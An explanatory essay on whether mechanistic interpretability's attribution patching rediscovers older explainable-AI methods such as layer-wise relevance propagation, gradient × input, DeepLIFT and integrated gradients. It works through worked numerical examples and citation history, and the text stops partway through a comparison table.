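# Did mechanistic interpretability rediscover gradient-based attribution?

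## What is attribution, and which two traditions are compared?

In machine learning, attribution means dividing a model's output, or a change in that output, among the model's inputs or internal parts by giving each a score. If a credit model rejects an applicant, an attribution over inputs might assign most of the rejection to income and a little to age, while an attribution over internal parts would divide it among the units inside the model that helped produce it. Two research traditions have developed such methods. Explainable AI grew up around image classifiers in the 2010s, and its methods have mostly scored inputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, now mostly language models, and its methods score internal parts. Since 2023, several of these methods have used formulas very similar to ones published years earlier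 in explainable AI. This raises the technical question of whether the calculations are the same and the historical question of whether the later authors knew the earlier work.

### Activations, gradients and straight-line estimates

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps, called a forward pass. The intermediate results are its activations. In a language model, the forward pass ends in logits, one score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The higher a token's logit, the more probable that token. To explain the output, a researcher must first choose a single number to explain, called the metric. For language models, the metric is usually the difference between the logits of two candidate next tokens.

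The gradient of a metric with respect to an activation is the rate at which the metric would change if that activation changed slightly. Standard software computes the gradients for all activations together in one backward pass, which runs from the metric towards the input and takes about as much compute as two forward passes.

The first-order Taylor approximation uses the gradient to replace a curve by the straight line that touches it at one point. Write m(a) for the metric as a function of one activation a, and g for the gradient at a. For a new value a′,

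m(a′) ≈ m(a) + g · (a′ − a)

Suppose m(a) = a². At a = 3, the metric is 9 and the gradient is 6. The linear estimate for a move to 3.1 is 9.6, close to the true value of 9.61, but for a move to 5 it is 21, and the true value is 25. The estimate can miss an effect entirely where the function is flat. Many networks contain units that output zero for any negative input and pass positive inputs through unchanged. At an input of −1, the gradient of such a unit is zero, so the linear estimate shows no effect from a move to 4, although the output rises from 0 to 4.

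When many activations in a layer change at once, the predicted change is the sum of gᵢ · (a′ᵢ − aᵢ) over those activations. Each term can serve as its activation's score, so the approximation is itself an attribution method. The sum is meaningful only within one layer, because activations in later layers depend on those in earlier ones and a sum across layers would count the same effect twice.

### The parts of a transformer

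Current language models are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this type of network in terms that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still use in their survey of the field. The model keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token of the prompt. This vector is the residual stream. It starts as an embedding that encodes the token and its position, and every layer then adds something to it:

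final residual stream = embedding + all attention-head outputs + all MLP outputs

An attention head moves information between tokens. It gives the current token and each earlier one a weight, forms a weighted average of what it extracts from them, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a larger set of numbers (the neurons), applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back to the original size. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model on which researchers have tried many of these methods, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

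The remaining piece is normalization, which rescales the vector to a standard size before each attention or MLP layer and again before the logits. The scaling factor depends on the whole vector, so one head's contribution to the logits depends slightly on what every other component wrote. Elhage and colleagues left normalization out of their analysis for simplicity, and Barez and colleagues treat it as a fixed rescaling for a given input.

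If the attention weights, the slopes of the MLP's nonlinear functions and the normalization factors stayed constant, the straight-line estimate would be exact, because everything else in a transformer is addition and multiplication by fixed matrices. An attribution method for transformers therefore needs a rule for handling those quantities, and much of the difference between methods comes from that rule.

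### Activation patching

Activation patching measures a component's effect by experiment, with no approximation. Its standard example is indirect object identification, a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. A sentence names two people, one of them gives something away, and the model must name the recipient. Across 100,000 examples, the model preferred the right name 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit with 26 attention heads. A circuit is a small subgraph of the model's components and connections that accounts for one behaviour. Some of the heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others turn attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name.

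Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, a write-up of a project begun at Anthropic, uses a pair of prompts that differ in one word. The first is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which calls for "Mary". In the second Mary does the giving, and the answer is "John". The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt where John gives, and store every activation. This is the source run.
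2. Run it on the prompt where Mary gives, and note the metric. This is the base run.
3. Run the second prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored value from the source run. Let the later layers recompute, and read the metric.

A large shift towards "Mary" means the copied activation carried information about who the giver was. Nanda patched the residual stream at every layer and position. In the early layers, the information was at the token for the giver's name. Around layers 7 and 8, it moved to the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Patching the tokens before the giver's name had no effect because they are the same in both prompts.

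The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that track the language. The experiment cannot locate processing that is the same for both prompts. With the John and Mary pair, for example, it cannot show how the model works out that a name should come next.

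The direction of patching also affects which components it identifies. Suppose a behaviour needs both component A and component B. Copying only A's activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it restores nothing, because B still has the wrong value. Copying in the opposite direction breaks the behaviour, which shows that A matters. If either component is enough on its own, the pattern reverses. An unchanged output therefore doesn't prove that the relevant information is elsewhere, although *PatchLens* (2026), an adaptation of these techniques for non-experts, uses this as a rule of thumb. Patching shows exactly what happens when one activation changes, but it is an imperfect guide to which components matter. Judging a gradient method by its agreement with patching has the same weakness.

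Patching takes a lot of compute because every score needs its own forward pass. The John and Mary prompt has 14 tokens, so patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at each position takes 2,016 passes. The model also has 36,864 MLP neurons, and patching each of them at each position takes more than half a million. For GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads and is tiny by present standards, a 100-token prompt needs 120,000 passes for the heads alone. Nanda grants that a sensible researcher would patch whole layers first and split up only the important ones. Even so, fine-grained patching soon becomes impractical on a large model. Attribution patching was meant to avoid this problem by using gradients to estimate the scores.

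Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought activation patching to language models from the statistics of cause and effect in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, citing definitions that Judea Pearl published in 2001. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, and patients treat them with aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin, which is the mediator. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as mediators between prompt and output to study gender bias. The model made "he" 0.14 times as probable as "she" after "The nurse said that", and 13.1 times as probable after "The man said that". They measured a neuron's indirect effect by keeping the nurse prompt and setting only that neuron to the value it takes under the man prompt, the operation now called activation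 patching.

Two of their results bear on attribution generally. On sentences where the model had to work out whom a pronoun meant, changing 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matched the effect of changing all of them. The sum of the effects of changing heads one at a time also came within about 11 per cent of the effect of changing them jointly, so additive scores were a fair description in this case. They can be less accurate when components are redundant. For example, Wang and colleagues found backup heads that take over copying names only when the usual heads are disabled.

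### Two traditions and an untidy map

Explainable AI aims to justify single predictions to the people who rely on them. Its Berlin tradition is centered at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin) and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI). In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) asked which pixels of an image counted for or against a classifier's decision, and by how much. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), passes the output score backward through the network layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. The group later applied LRP to text classifiers in *What is relevant in a text document?* (2017). By 2020 the field was large enough for a long review, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* by Samek, Montavon and colleagues, which concentrates on "post-hoc"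 explanation, meaning the explanation of models after training.

Mechanistic interpretability began with a different goal, which was to work out the algorithms a network has learned. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI, studied an image classifier neuron by neuron and read small algorithms off its weights, such as the way early line detectors combine into curve detectors. Several of the researchers moved to Anthropic, where Elhage and colleagues extended the work to transformers and compared it to recovering source code from a compiled program. Saphra and Wiegreffe write in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods, which highlight the important pixels of an image and were increasingly distrusted at the time. They count LRP among those methods.

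"Berlin" and "Anthropic" are shorthand for two traditions that both include work done elsewhere. On the Berlin side, integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path, came from Google, and DeepLIFT, a close relative of LRP, came from Stanford. On the Anthropic side, Michael Hanna and Sandro Pezzelle were in Amsterdam when they helped to bring integrated gradients into circuit discovery, and Barez and colleagues' survey has co-authors at a Max Planck institute and the Università della Svizzera italiana. Vig and colleagues, who fit neither tradition, came from research on natural language processing at Salesforce, Harvard and two Israeli universities. They cited the Berlin work among saliency methods that usually ignore a model's internal structure, and added that such scores could in principle be computed for internal representations.

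### What would count as rediscovery

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) come close to the view that the newer methods are old ones renamed. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, they class both attribution patching and gradient × input, an older way to score inputs, as first-order gradient methods, and conclude that the fields differ mainly in perspective and little in technique. Saphra and Wiegreffe also write of reinvented methods, but the neglected work they have in mind is mostly earlier research on language models, so their criticism does not settle whether LRP was reinvented.

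Defenders of the newer work can answer that it addresses a different causal question. In their survey, Barez and colleagues reserve the word "mechanistic" for analyses that intervene on a model's internals, and say that input attribution identifies which inputs matter without showing how the model uses them. On this view, estimating what would happen if one attention head took its value from another prompt differs from producing a heatmap over pixels, even if the formulas are similar. They concede that the two approaches begin to overlap once researchers apply attribution to internal representations.

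Another, deflationary view is that both lines of work follow from the same elementary calculus. Bach and colleagues wrote out a first-order Taylor formula for classifiers in 2015. Nanda calls the key step in deriving attribution patching "basic multivariate calculus". Two groups that each want to estimate a change with little computation will both use a derivative, even if neither has read the other's work.

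"Rediscovery" is too vague to decide between these views, so I use three narrower terms. *Reinvention* means arriving at an existing method without knowing its source, *borrowing* means using an existing method and citing its source, and *extension* means adding a new part to a known method. Vig and colleagues borrowed Pearl's definitions of direct and indirect effects. Wang and colleagues then extended Vig's approach with path patching, in which the copied activation reaches only chosen later components, and they credited the work they were generalizing. Reinvention is harder to establish than borrowing or extension, because authors may know a work without citing it.

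## How did the earlier propagation and Taylor methods work?

Explainable AI developed its main backward-pass attribution methods between 2010 and 2019. They work back from a model's output towards its inputs, and they differ mostly in how they treat the nonlinear units on the way. A very small function is enough to show the differences. Suppose a unit h feeds the metric through

m = 4 · max(0, h − 1)

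and h = 3 for the input in question, so that m = 8. If h dropped to a reference value of 0, the metric would drop to 0 too, so the true effect of h relative to that reference is 8. The max(0, ·) part is the kind of unit described earlier that outputs zero for any negative input. It is called a ReLU (rectified linear unit). The −1 is a bias, a constant that the network adds whatever its input is. Here it works as a threshold, because h has no effect on the metric until it exceeds 1.

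### Local gradients

The oldest approach uses the gradient itself as the score. David Baehrens and colleagues proposed this for classifiers in 2010. Karen Simonyan and colleagues applied it to deep image networks in 2013, displaying the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel as a "saliency map". Bach and colleagues cite earlier surveys from ecological modelling that list partial derivatives among the ways to rank a neural network's input variables.

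In the example, the gradient at h = 3 is 4, and it would still be 4 at h = 300, because it measures how sensitive the metric is to h, not how much h contributed. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments. A model predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000. Multiplying each gradient by the amount invested gives these contributions.

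That product is gradient × input:

score of xᵢ = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ

For h, the product is 3 · 4 = 12, which is more than the whole metric. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order Taylor estimate of how much the output would change if the input went to zero. The estimate is too large here because it extends the slope at h = 3 down to 0, although the function is flat below 1.

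Accounts differ on who introduced gradient × input. Ancona and colleagues credit Shrikumar's group at Stanford, but *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) had already described Simonyan's group as multiplying the gradient by the data point.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues thought gradients at the input were unsuitable for explaining a classifier's prediction. The gradient at a point has no direct relationship to the function's value there, and it need not point towards the nearest input on which the classifier would be undecided. They wanted scores that add up to the prediction, a property known as conservation. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) therefore passes the output score, which they call relevance, back through the network and keeps the total relevance the same at every layer.

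Conservation alone barely constrains how a rule distributes relevance among the inputs. Bach and colleagues gave a rule for a linear classifier that conserves the total but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so no input can count against it. Montavon and colleagues later gave a more extreme example, a rule that assigns the entire output to the first pixel of every image. The original paper therefore defines LRP as a set of constraints, which many different rules can satisfy.

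The basic rule, now called the 0-rule, shares out relevance in proportion to what each input contributed in the forward pass. Suppose unit i has activation xᵢ and connects to unit j with weight wᵢⱼ. It then contributes zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ to unit j, whose summed input zⱼ consists of all such contributions plus the bias bⱼ. If unit j has relevance Rⱼ, unit i receives

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

and its total relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the units it feeds. In the example, the ReLU has a summed input of 3 − 1 = 2 and a relevance of 8. The unit h contributed 3 of the 2, so it receives 3/2 · 8 = 12. The bias contributed −1 and receives −4. Relevance is conserved only if one counts the bias, because the inputs alone receive Rⱼ · (1 − bⱼ/zⱼ).

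The 0-rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 100 and −99, a unit with a relevance of 1 would pass down scores of 100 and −99. Two modifications limit this effect:

- The ε-rule adds a small constant ε to the denominator, with the same sign as zⱼ. With ε = 0.5 in the example, h receives 9.6, the bias receives −3.2, and the remaining 1.6 disappears into the constant.
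- The γ-rule replaces each weight w by w + γ·max(0, w), which favours positive contributions. With γ = 2, h receives 9 and the bias −1. As γ grows, the score of h approaches 8 and the bias's share approaches zero.

The ε-rule comes from the 2015 paper, and the γ-rule comes from a 2019 overview by Montavon and four co-authors. The 2015 paper also has an αβ-rule, which distributes relevance separately among positive and negative contributions and weights the two parts by α and β, with α + β = 1. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 ignores negative contributions and gives h exactly 8. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) recommend the ε-rule for sparser, less noisy explanations and the γ-rule for emphasizing positive evidence over negative.

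So LRP can give h any value from 8 to 12, depending on the rule. Researchers at first chose among the rules by trial and judgment, which is how Montavon and colleagues described the original paper, which several of them had co-written.

Bach and colleagues also insisted that LRP was not a gradient method. It needs neither a second reference point nor a differentiable function, and they applied it to older image classifiers with discontinuous features. They concluded that LRP was a more general principle than Taylor series or partial derivatives.

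### Deep Taylor decomposition

The same 2015 paper contained a rival approach based on Taylor expansions. It looks for a root point x̃, an input close to x at which the classifier's output is zero, and scores each input by

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∂m/∂xᵢ, with the gradient taken at x̃

In an example from Montavon and colleagues, x is a photograph of a building and x̃ is the same photograph with the building blurred. The difference between the two photographs contains only the building, and the gradient weights its pixels. Montavon and colleagues credit the idea to work outside machine learning by Bazen and Joutard, who had extended an econometric decomposition method to nonlinear functions.

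Finding a suitable root point for a whole network is hard. The search is slow and may fail, and it can end at an image that looks identical to the original, since tiny changes to an image are often enough to alter a network's output. Montavon and colleagues avoided this search by making a separate Taylor expansion at each unit, which they called deep Taylor decomposition. The procedure runs as follows:

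1. Set the relevance of the output unit equal to its activation.
2. Treat the relevance of each unit as a function of the activations in the layer below.
3. Choose a root point at which that function is zero, and expand around it.
4. Give each lower unit its term of the expansion, add up what it receives from all the units above, and repeat one layer down.

In the example, the natural root point is h = 1, where the ReLU switches on. The slope just above that point is 4, so h receives 4 · (3 − 1) = 8 and the bias receives nothing.

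A unit with more than one input has many root points, and each leads to a different propagation rule. For example, a unit that computes max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 3) outputs 3 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 4. If inputs can take any value, Montavon and colleagues choose the nearest root point, here (−0.2, 3.4). This gives the w²-rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, so x₁ scores 2.4 and x₂ scores 0.6. But if the inputs are outputs of other ReLUs, they cannot be negative, which rules out that root point. Montavon and colleagues then scale down the inputs with positive weights until the unit's output reaches zero, here at (0.5, 2). This gives the z⁺-rule, which divides relevance in proportion to positive contributions, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 2.

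When all inputs are positive, the z⁺-rule is the same as the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0. This provided a derivation for a setting that Bach and colleagues had chosen by hand, which was the goal. To extend the derivation to deep networks, Montavon and colleagues assumed that a unit's relevance is roughly its activation times a positive constant. The single-layer rules then apply at every layer, with no search for root points.

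Montavon and colleagues tested deep Taylor decomposition on pairs of handwritten digits, using a network that had to output 100 if one of the two was a 0, 1, 2 or 3. A Taylor expansion of the whole network around a nearby root point lost much of the relevance before it reached the pixels, while deep Taylor decomposition kept all of it and assigned most of it to the correct digit. The z⁺- and w²-rules never produce negative scores. Montavon and colleagues wanted this property, but it assumes that the image contains no evidence against the prediction. Ancona and colleagues found that inputs often contain such evidence, and excluded deep Taylor decomposition from their comparison for this reason.

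### DeepLIFT and integrated gradients

Like any first-order estimate, gradient × input can fail where the function is flat. Shrikumar and colleagues constructed a network that outputs 0.5 when both inputs are 0 and 0.1 when both are −1. When both are −1, a ReLU between the inputs and the output is switched off, so both gradients are zero. Gradient × input therefore assigns zero to each input, even though changing them from 0 to −1 lowers the output by 0.4.

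Their method, DeepLIFT, compares every activation with the value it takes on a reference input. At each nonlinear function f, it uses the slope between the two values in place of the gradient:

slope = (f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄)

where z̄ is the summed input on the reference run. These slopes then combine across layers by the chain rule, just as gradients do. In the example, the summed input is 2 on the actual run and −1 on the reference run, and the ReLU outputs 2 and 0. The slope is therefore 2/3, and h receives 2/3 · 4 · 3 = 8. In the network with two inputs of −1, DeepLIFT divides the −0.4 between them in proportion one to two.

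Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on genomics as well as images. They trained a network to detect DNA sequences containing two particular patterns, then compared the methods' scores for each letter of a sequence that had both. DeepLIFT highlighted both patterns, while gradient × input missed one.

Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan at Google published in 2017, deals with flat regions by sampling the gradient at many points. It moves the whole input along a straight line from a reference x̄ to its actual value x and averages the gradient on the way:

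score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂xᵢ (x̄ + t(x − x̄)) dt

As h moves from 0 to 3, the gradient is 0 for the first third and 4 for the rest. Its average is 8/3, so the score is 3 · 8/3 = 8. The scores always add up to the difference between the outputs at x and at the reference. This is the conservation property under the name "completeness".

In practice, a sum over a finite number of steps approximates the integral, and each step needs its own backward pass. Too few steps can give the wrong answer. In the example, evaluating the gradient at the midpoints of two equal steps gives a score of 6, while four steps give 9. The revised DeepLIFT paper, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), acknowledges that integrated gradients solves the problem of flat regions, but objects to the added computation and argues that the results can still be highly misleading.

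DeepLIFT can be seen as an approximation to integrated gradients that takes less compute, because it averages the slope of each nonlinear function separately and needs only one backward pass. The chain rule does not generally hold for average slopes, so the approximation is not guaranteed to be accurate. Ancona and colleagues found that the two methods agreed closely on most of their networks. The exception was a recurrent network that multiplies activations together, where DeepLIFT's scores did not add up to the change in the output. Shrikumar and colleagues' 2016 version had a separate rule for products, which divides the joint effect equally between the two factors, but Ancona and colleagues tested the method without it. The exception matters for language models because attention heads also multiply activations together.

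The agreement on 8 in the example means little, because when there is only one input and the bias gets no share, any method that conserves the total must give that input 8. The methods differ in how they divide a total among several inputs, as the w²- and z⁺-rules showed.

### Why these methods form one family

In 2016 it turned out that LRP was much closer to gradients than its inventors had suggested. The proof by Shrikumar and colleagues is short. In a ReLU network, an active unit's output aⱼ equals its summed input, so the fraction in the 0-rule becomes aᵢwᵢⱼ/aⱼ. Now apply the rule twice, from an output unit k through the active units j of a middle layer to an input i, starting with a relevance equal to the output's activation aₖ:

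Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / aⱼ) · (aⱼwⱼₖ / aₖ) · aₖ = aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼwⱼₖ

Every activation except aᵢ cancels, leaving aᵢ times a sum of products of weights. That sum is the gradient of the output with respect to unit i, so the 0-rule gives exactly gradient × input. The cancellation works for any number of layers. Inactive ReLUs don't change this, because they pass nothing back under either method.

Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues proved the same result later that year. One of them was Klaus-Robert Müller of TU Berlin, who co-authored both the original LRP paper and the deep Taylor paper, so the Berlin group knew of the equivalence early on. The revised DeepLIFT paper relied on the equivalence to compare DeepLIFT with gradient × input instead of LRP, because its authors knew of no version of LRP that ran on graphics processors.

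Ancona and colleagues extended the result to other nonlinear functions. They showed that LRP with the ε-rule, for a negligibly small ε, is gradient × input with one change to the backward pass. Wherever the chain rule calls for the slope of a nonlinear function f, LRP uses the ratio of its output to its input. DeepLIFT fits the same pattern with a different slope, and with the input's difference from the reference in place of the input itself. For the example, where the ReLU has a summed input of 2 on the actual run and −1 on the reference run, the methods compare as follows:

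| Method | Slope used for the ReLU | Value | Score of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | gradient at z | 1 | 1 · 4 · 3 = 12 |
| LRP, 0-rule | f(z)/z | 2/2 = 1 | 1 · 4 · 3 = 12 |
| DeepLIFT | (f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄) | 2/3 | 2/3 · 4 · 3 = 8 |
| Integrated gradients | gradient averaged along the path | 2/3 | 2/3 · 4 · 3 = 8 |

The change affects only the nonlinear functions, so anyone with standard software can implement LRP or DeepLIFT by overriding a few lines of the gradient computation. Integrated gradients needs no override because it averages ordinary gradients from several backward passes.

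The conditions on these results are easy to misstate. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), for instance, reports that gradient × input equals both LRP and DeepLIFT in ReLU networks without biases. Ancona and colleagues require the absence of biases only for DeepLIFT, which must also use a reference of zero. For LRP, they allow biases as long as these count in the denominator and can receive relevance of their own. The 0-rule therefore assigns 12 to h and −4 to the bias, while gradient × input gives only the 12.

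For smooth functions, LRP scores no longer equal plain gradient × input. For example, tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at 1. At an input of 2, its gradient is about 0.07, but its output divided by its input is about 0.48, so the LRP score is nearly seven times as large as gradient × input. If a function's output is not zero when its input is zero, the ratio of output to input can become enormous near zero, and Ancona and colleagues found that the ε-rule then produced meaningless scores. GPT-2 and most later language models use smooth functions instead of ReLUs, so applying LRP to them means choosing a modified backward pass, which gives different results from ordinary gradients.

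The z⁺- and γ-rules need a broader description because they alter the weights as well as the slopes. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues write every LRP score as an activation times a "propagation coefficient" that replaces the gradient. This is informative because a single backward pass computes the coefficients for the whole network, using only local replacements for the ordinary derivatives. Without that, the formula would be trivial, since any score can be written as the activation times something. In this sense, gradient-based and propagation-based methods are one family, and they differ in their reference values and in the slopes they use at each unit.

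Papers still disagree about which methods to call gradient methods. Zhang and colleagues include integrated gradients. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, also include LRP. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues classify LRP and DeepLIFT separately, as propagation methods, because they regard replacing noisy gradients as the whole advantage. Both usages are defensible, but a reader who takes the labels literally could easily miss that an LRP score and a gradient score may be the same number.

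Ancona and colleagues also tested how well the scores predict what happens when inputs are removed. They set random groups of inputs to zero and compared the change in the output with the sum of the group's scores. Scores found by removing one input at a time predicted the change best for small groups, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were generally better for large ones. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of these methods can be right for groups of every size unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per input cannot represent interactions between inputs.

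### The objection to deep Taylor decomposition

If LRP's rules are modified gradients, the modifications need a justification. Montavon and colleagues offered deep Taylor decomposition as that justification, and later papers cited it as a reason to trust LRP's explanations. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) argue that it cannot justify the modifications because the root point can be chosen too freely.

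In the two-input unit from above, the scores depend on the choice of root point. The unit's output was 3, and the z⁺-rule expanded around (0.5, 2) to give scores of 1 and 2. But (0, 3) is also an admissible root point and gives 2 and 1, as is (1, 1), which gives 0 and 3. All three pairs add up to the output and contain no negative scores, but they don't all give the higher score to the same input. Montavon and colleagues' criterion, the range of values that inputs can take, does not determine which one to use.

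In deeper networks, Sixt and Landgraf distinguish two cases. If a layer's root point stays fixed when the layer's input changes slightly, they prove that the whole recursion collapses to

score = gradient · (input − root point)

which is gradient × input measured from a reference. Deep Taylor decomposition then adds nothing to the gradients it was meant to improve on. If the root point moves with the input, its own rate of change enters the calculation. Suppose a unit's relevance is w · (a − ã(a)), where a is its input and ã(a) the root point. The next expansion down needs the derivative of this expression, which is w · (1 − ã′(a)). By choosing how ã varies with a, one can give this derivative any value. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory can justify any explanation whatsoever, and so justifies none in particular.

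Sixt and Landgraf also found that the standard rules violate the theory's own conditions. A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input, where the gradient is constant. Montavon and colleagues had required biases to be zero or negative so that the origin would always be a root point. Sixt and Landgraf reply with a unit whose bias is −1, like the one in the example. Its output and gradient are both zero at the origin, so a proper expansion there would give h a score of 0. In a small random network with three layers, the γ-rule's root points had the same gradient as the input in only 38.7 per cent of cases. Because the network was untrained, this result is enough for a counterexample but is weak evidence of how often the violation occurs in practice.

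Sixt, Granz and Landgraf made an earlier version of this criticism in 2020, when they showed that heatmaps from LRP's z⁺-rule barely depend on a network's later layers. Multiplying many matrices of positive numbers produces nearly the same pattern whatever the starting point, so explaining a different class changes little except the heatmap's overall scale. Wojciech Samek, who helped develop LRP, replied in 2022 with Leila Arras and Ahmed Osman. They tested the z⁺-rule on questions about pictures of simple objects, and it reliably highlighted the object that the question was about. They suggested that the failure might become serious only in networks with a very large number of layers.

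Sixt and Landgraf repeated this test with a network that answered 93.5 per cent of the questions correctly. The heatmap changed when they changed the question, but it stayed visibly the same when they kept the question and asked for an explanation of a wrong answer. The question enters this network early and the answer comes out at the end, so the heatmap could highlight the right object without reflecting how the network chose its answer. This is strong evidence against using the z⁺-rule throughout a network, but not against all of LRP. Kohlbrenner and colleagues, also from the Berlin group, had reported in 2020 that heatmaps respond to the class again if the z⁺-rule is used for early layers and the 0-rule for late ones. Sixt and Landgraf accept that result, but point out that such a heatmap is still insensitive to the later convolutional layers.

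These replies concern how particular rules behave and do not answer the theoretical objection. Earlier LRP papers had already conceded that objection in some respects. The 2015 papers call the expansion point a free parameter, and the 2019 overview advises users to ask people which kind of explanation they find most understandable. That may be reasonable advice for designing a heatmap, but it does not provide a derivation of the rules. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, two of whom are at TU Berlin, still present deep Taylor decomposition as the framework behind LRP, but their case for particular rules does not depend on it because they check the resulting scores against activation patching.

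## Is attribution patching the same calculation as gradient times input?

Attribution patching uses a linear approximation to estimate the outcome of activation patching. Its formula is gradient × input, with the input measured from a reference value. The main difference is that the reference comes from a second prompt. Nanda worked on the method in February and March 2022, after Chris Olah suggested looking at gradient-based approximations.

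### Three passes instead of thousands

When activation patching changes a single activation a, the metric is a function m(a) of that activation alone, so the true effect of the patch is m(a_source) − m(a_base). The first-order Taylor approximation around a_base gives the attribution patching score:

score of a = (a_source − a_base) · ∂m/∂a, with the gradient taken in the base run

The procedure has four steps:

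1. Run the model on the source prompt and store every activation.
2. Run it on the base prompt and store every activation.
3. Run one backward pass from the base run's metric and store the gradient for every activation.
4. For each component, subtract the base activation from the source activation and multiply by the gradient. If the activation is a vector, do this for each entry and add up the products.

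All components share the first three steps, and the last step takes almost no compute. The three shared passes take about as much compute as four forward passes, however many components there are. Exhaustively patching the heads of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, so Nanda estimates a speed-up of 30,000 times. The saving over a selective search would be smaller. Exhaustively patching individual neurons in large models takes far more passes. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt, each of which would need its own forward pass.

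### The identity with gradient × input

If the activation in the source run is zero, the score is −a_base · ∂m/∂a, which is gradient × input with the sign reversed. The sign changes because gradient × input measures the activation's current contribution, while patching measures the effect of removing it. Otherwise, the formula is the same except that the reference is the activation from the contrasting prompt. Using a reference was not new either, since DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both do it.

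The direction of patching determines which older formula results. Nanda mostly copies activations from the prompt of interest into the contrasting prompt, so the gradient comes from the contrasting prompt. This is the Taylor formula that Bach and colleagues used in 2015, except that they took the gradient at a root point, an input with an output of zero, instead of at a prompt with a different answer. Kramár and colleagues copy in the opposite direction, so the gradient comes from the prompt of interest, as it does in gradient × input.

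Even comparing closely matched inputs has a precedent in work on images. In *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) trained a network to turn an image of one class into a similar image of another. They multiplied the difference between the two images by the gradient at the generated image, and did the same for feature maps inside the classifier. To check the scores, they copied the highlighted pixels from the real image into the generated one and measured how much the classifier's output changed, which is activation patching applied to pixels. Their goal was still a map over the image, and they used the feature-map scores only to produce it.

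Some recent papers treat attribution patching and gradient times input as the same method. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) apply the two-prompt formula to a language model's internal components, call it input-times-gradient, and credit it to Shrikumar and colleagues. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) goes too far by scoring a connection as its activation times its gradient with no reference, which is correct only when the source activation is zero.

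Nanda's post also includes "attention attribution", a variant that uses only one prompt. It multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, so it is exactly activation times gradient. Nanda describes it as a linear estimate of the effect of setting the weight to zero. On the John and Mary task, ranking heads by their largest score picked out many of the important ones. Connections with a large attention weight but little influence on the metric received low scores.

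The algebra is the same without the second, contrasting prompt, but the scores no longer exclude processing that the two prompts would share. A component that only helps establish that a name should come next can therefore also score highly, and Nanda suspects that this happened.

### Where the straight line fails

The example function m = 4 · max(0, h − 1) shows the two ways the estimate can go wrong. Suppose h is 0 in one run and 3 in the other.

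| Patch | True change in m | Gradient in the base run | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| h from 0 to 3 | +8 | 0 | 3 · 0 = 0 |
| h from 3 to 0 | −8 | 4 | −3 · 4 = −12 |

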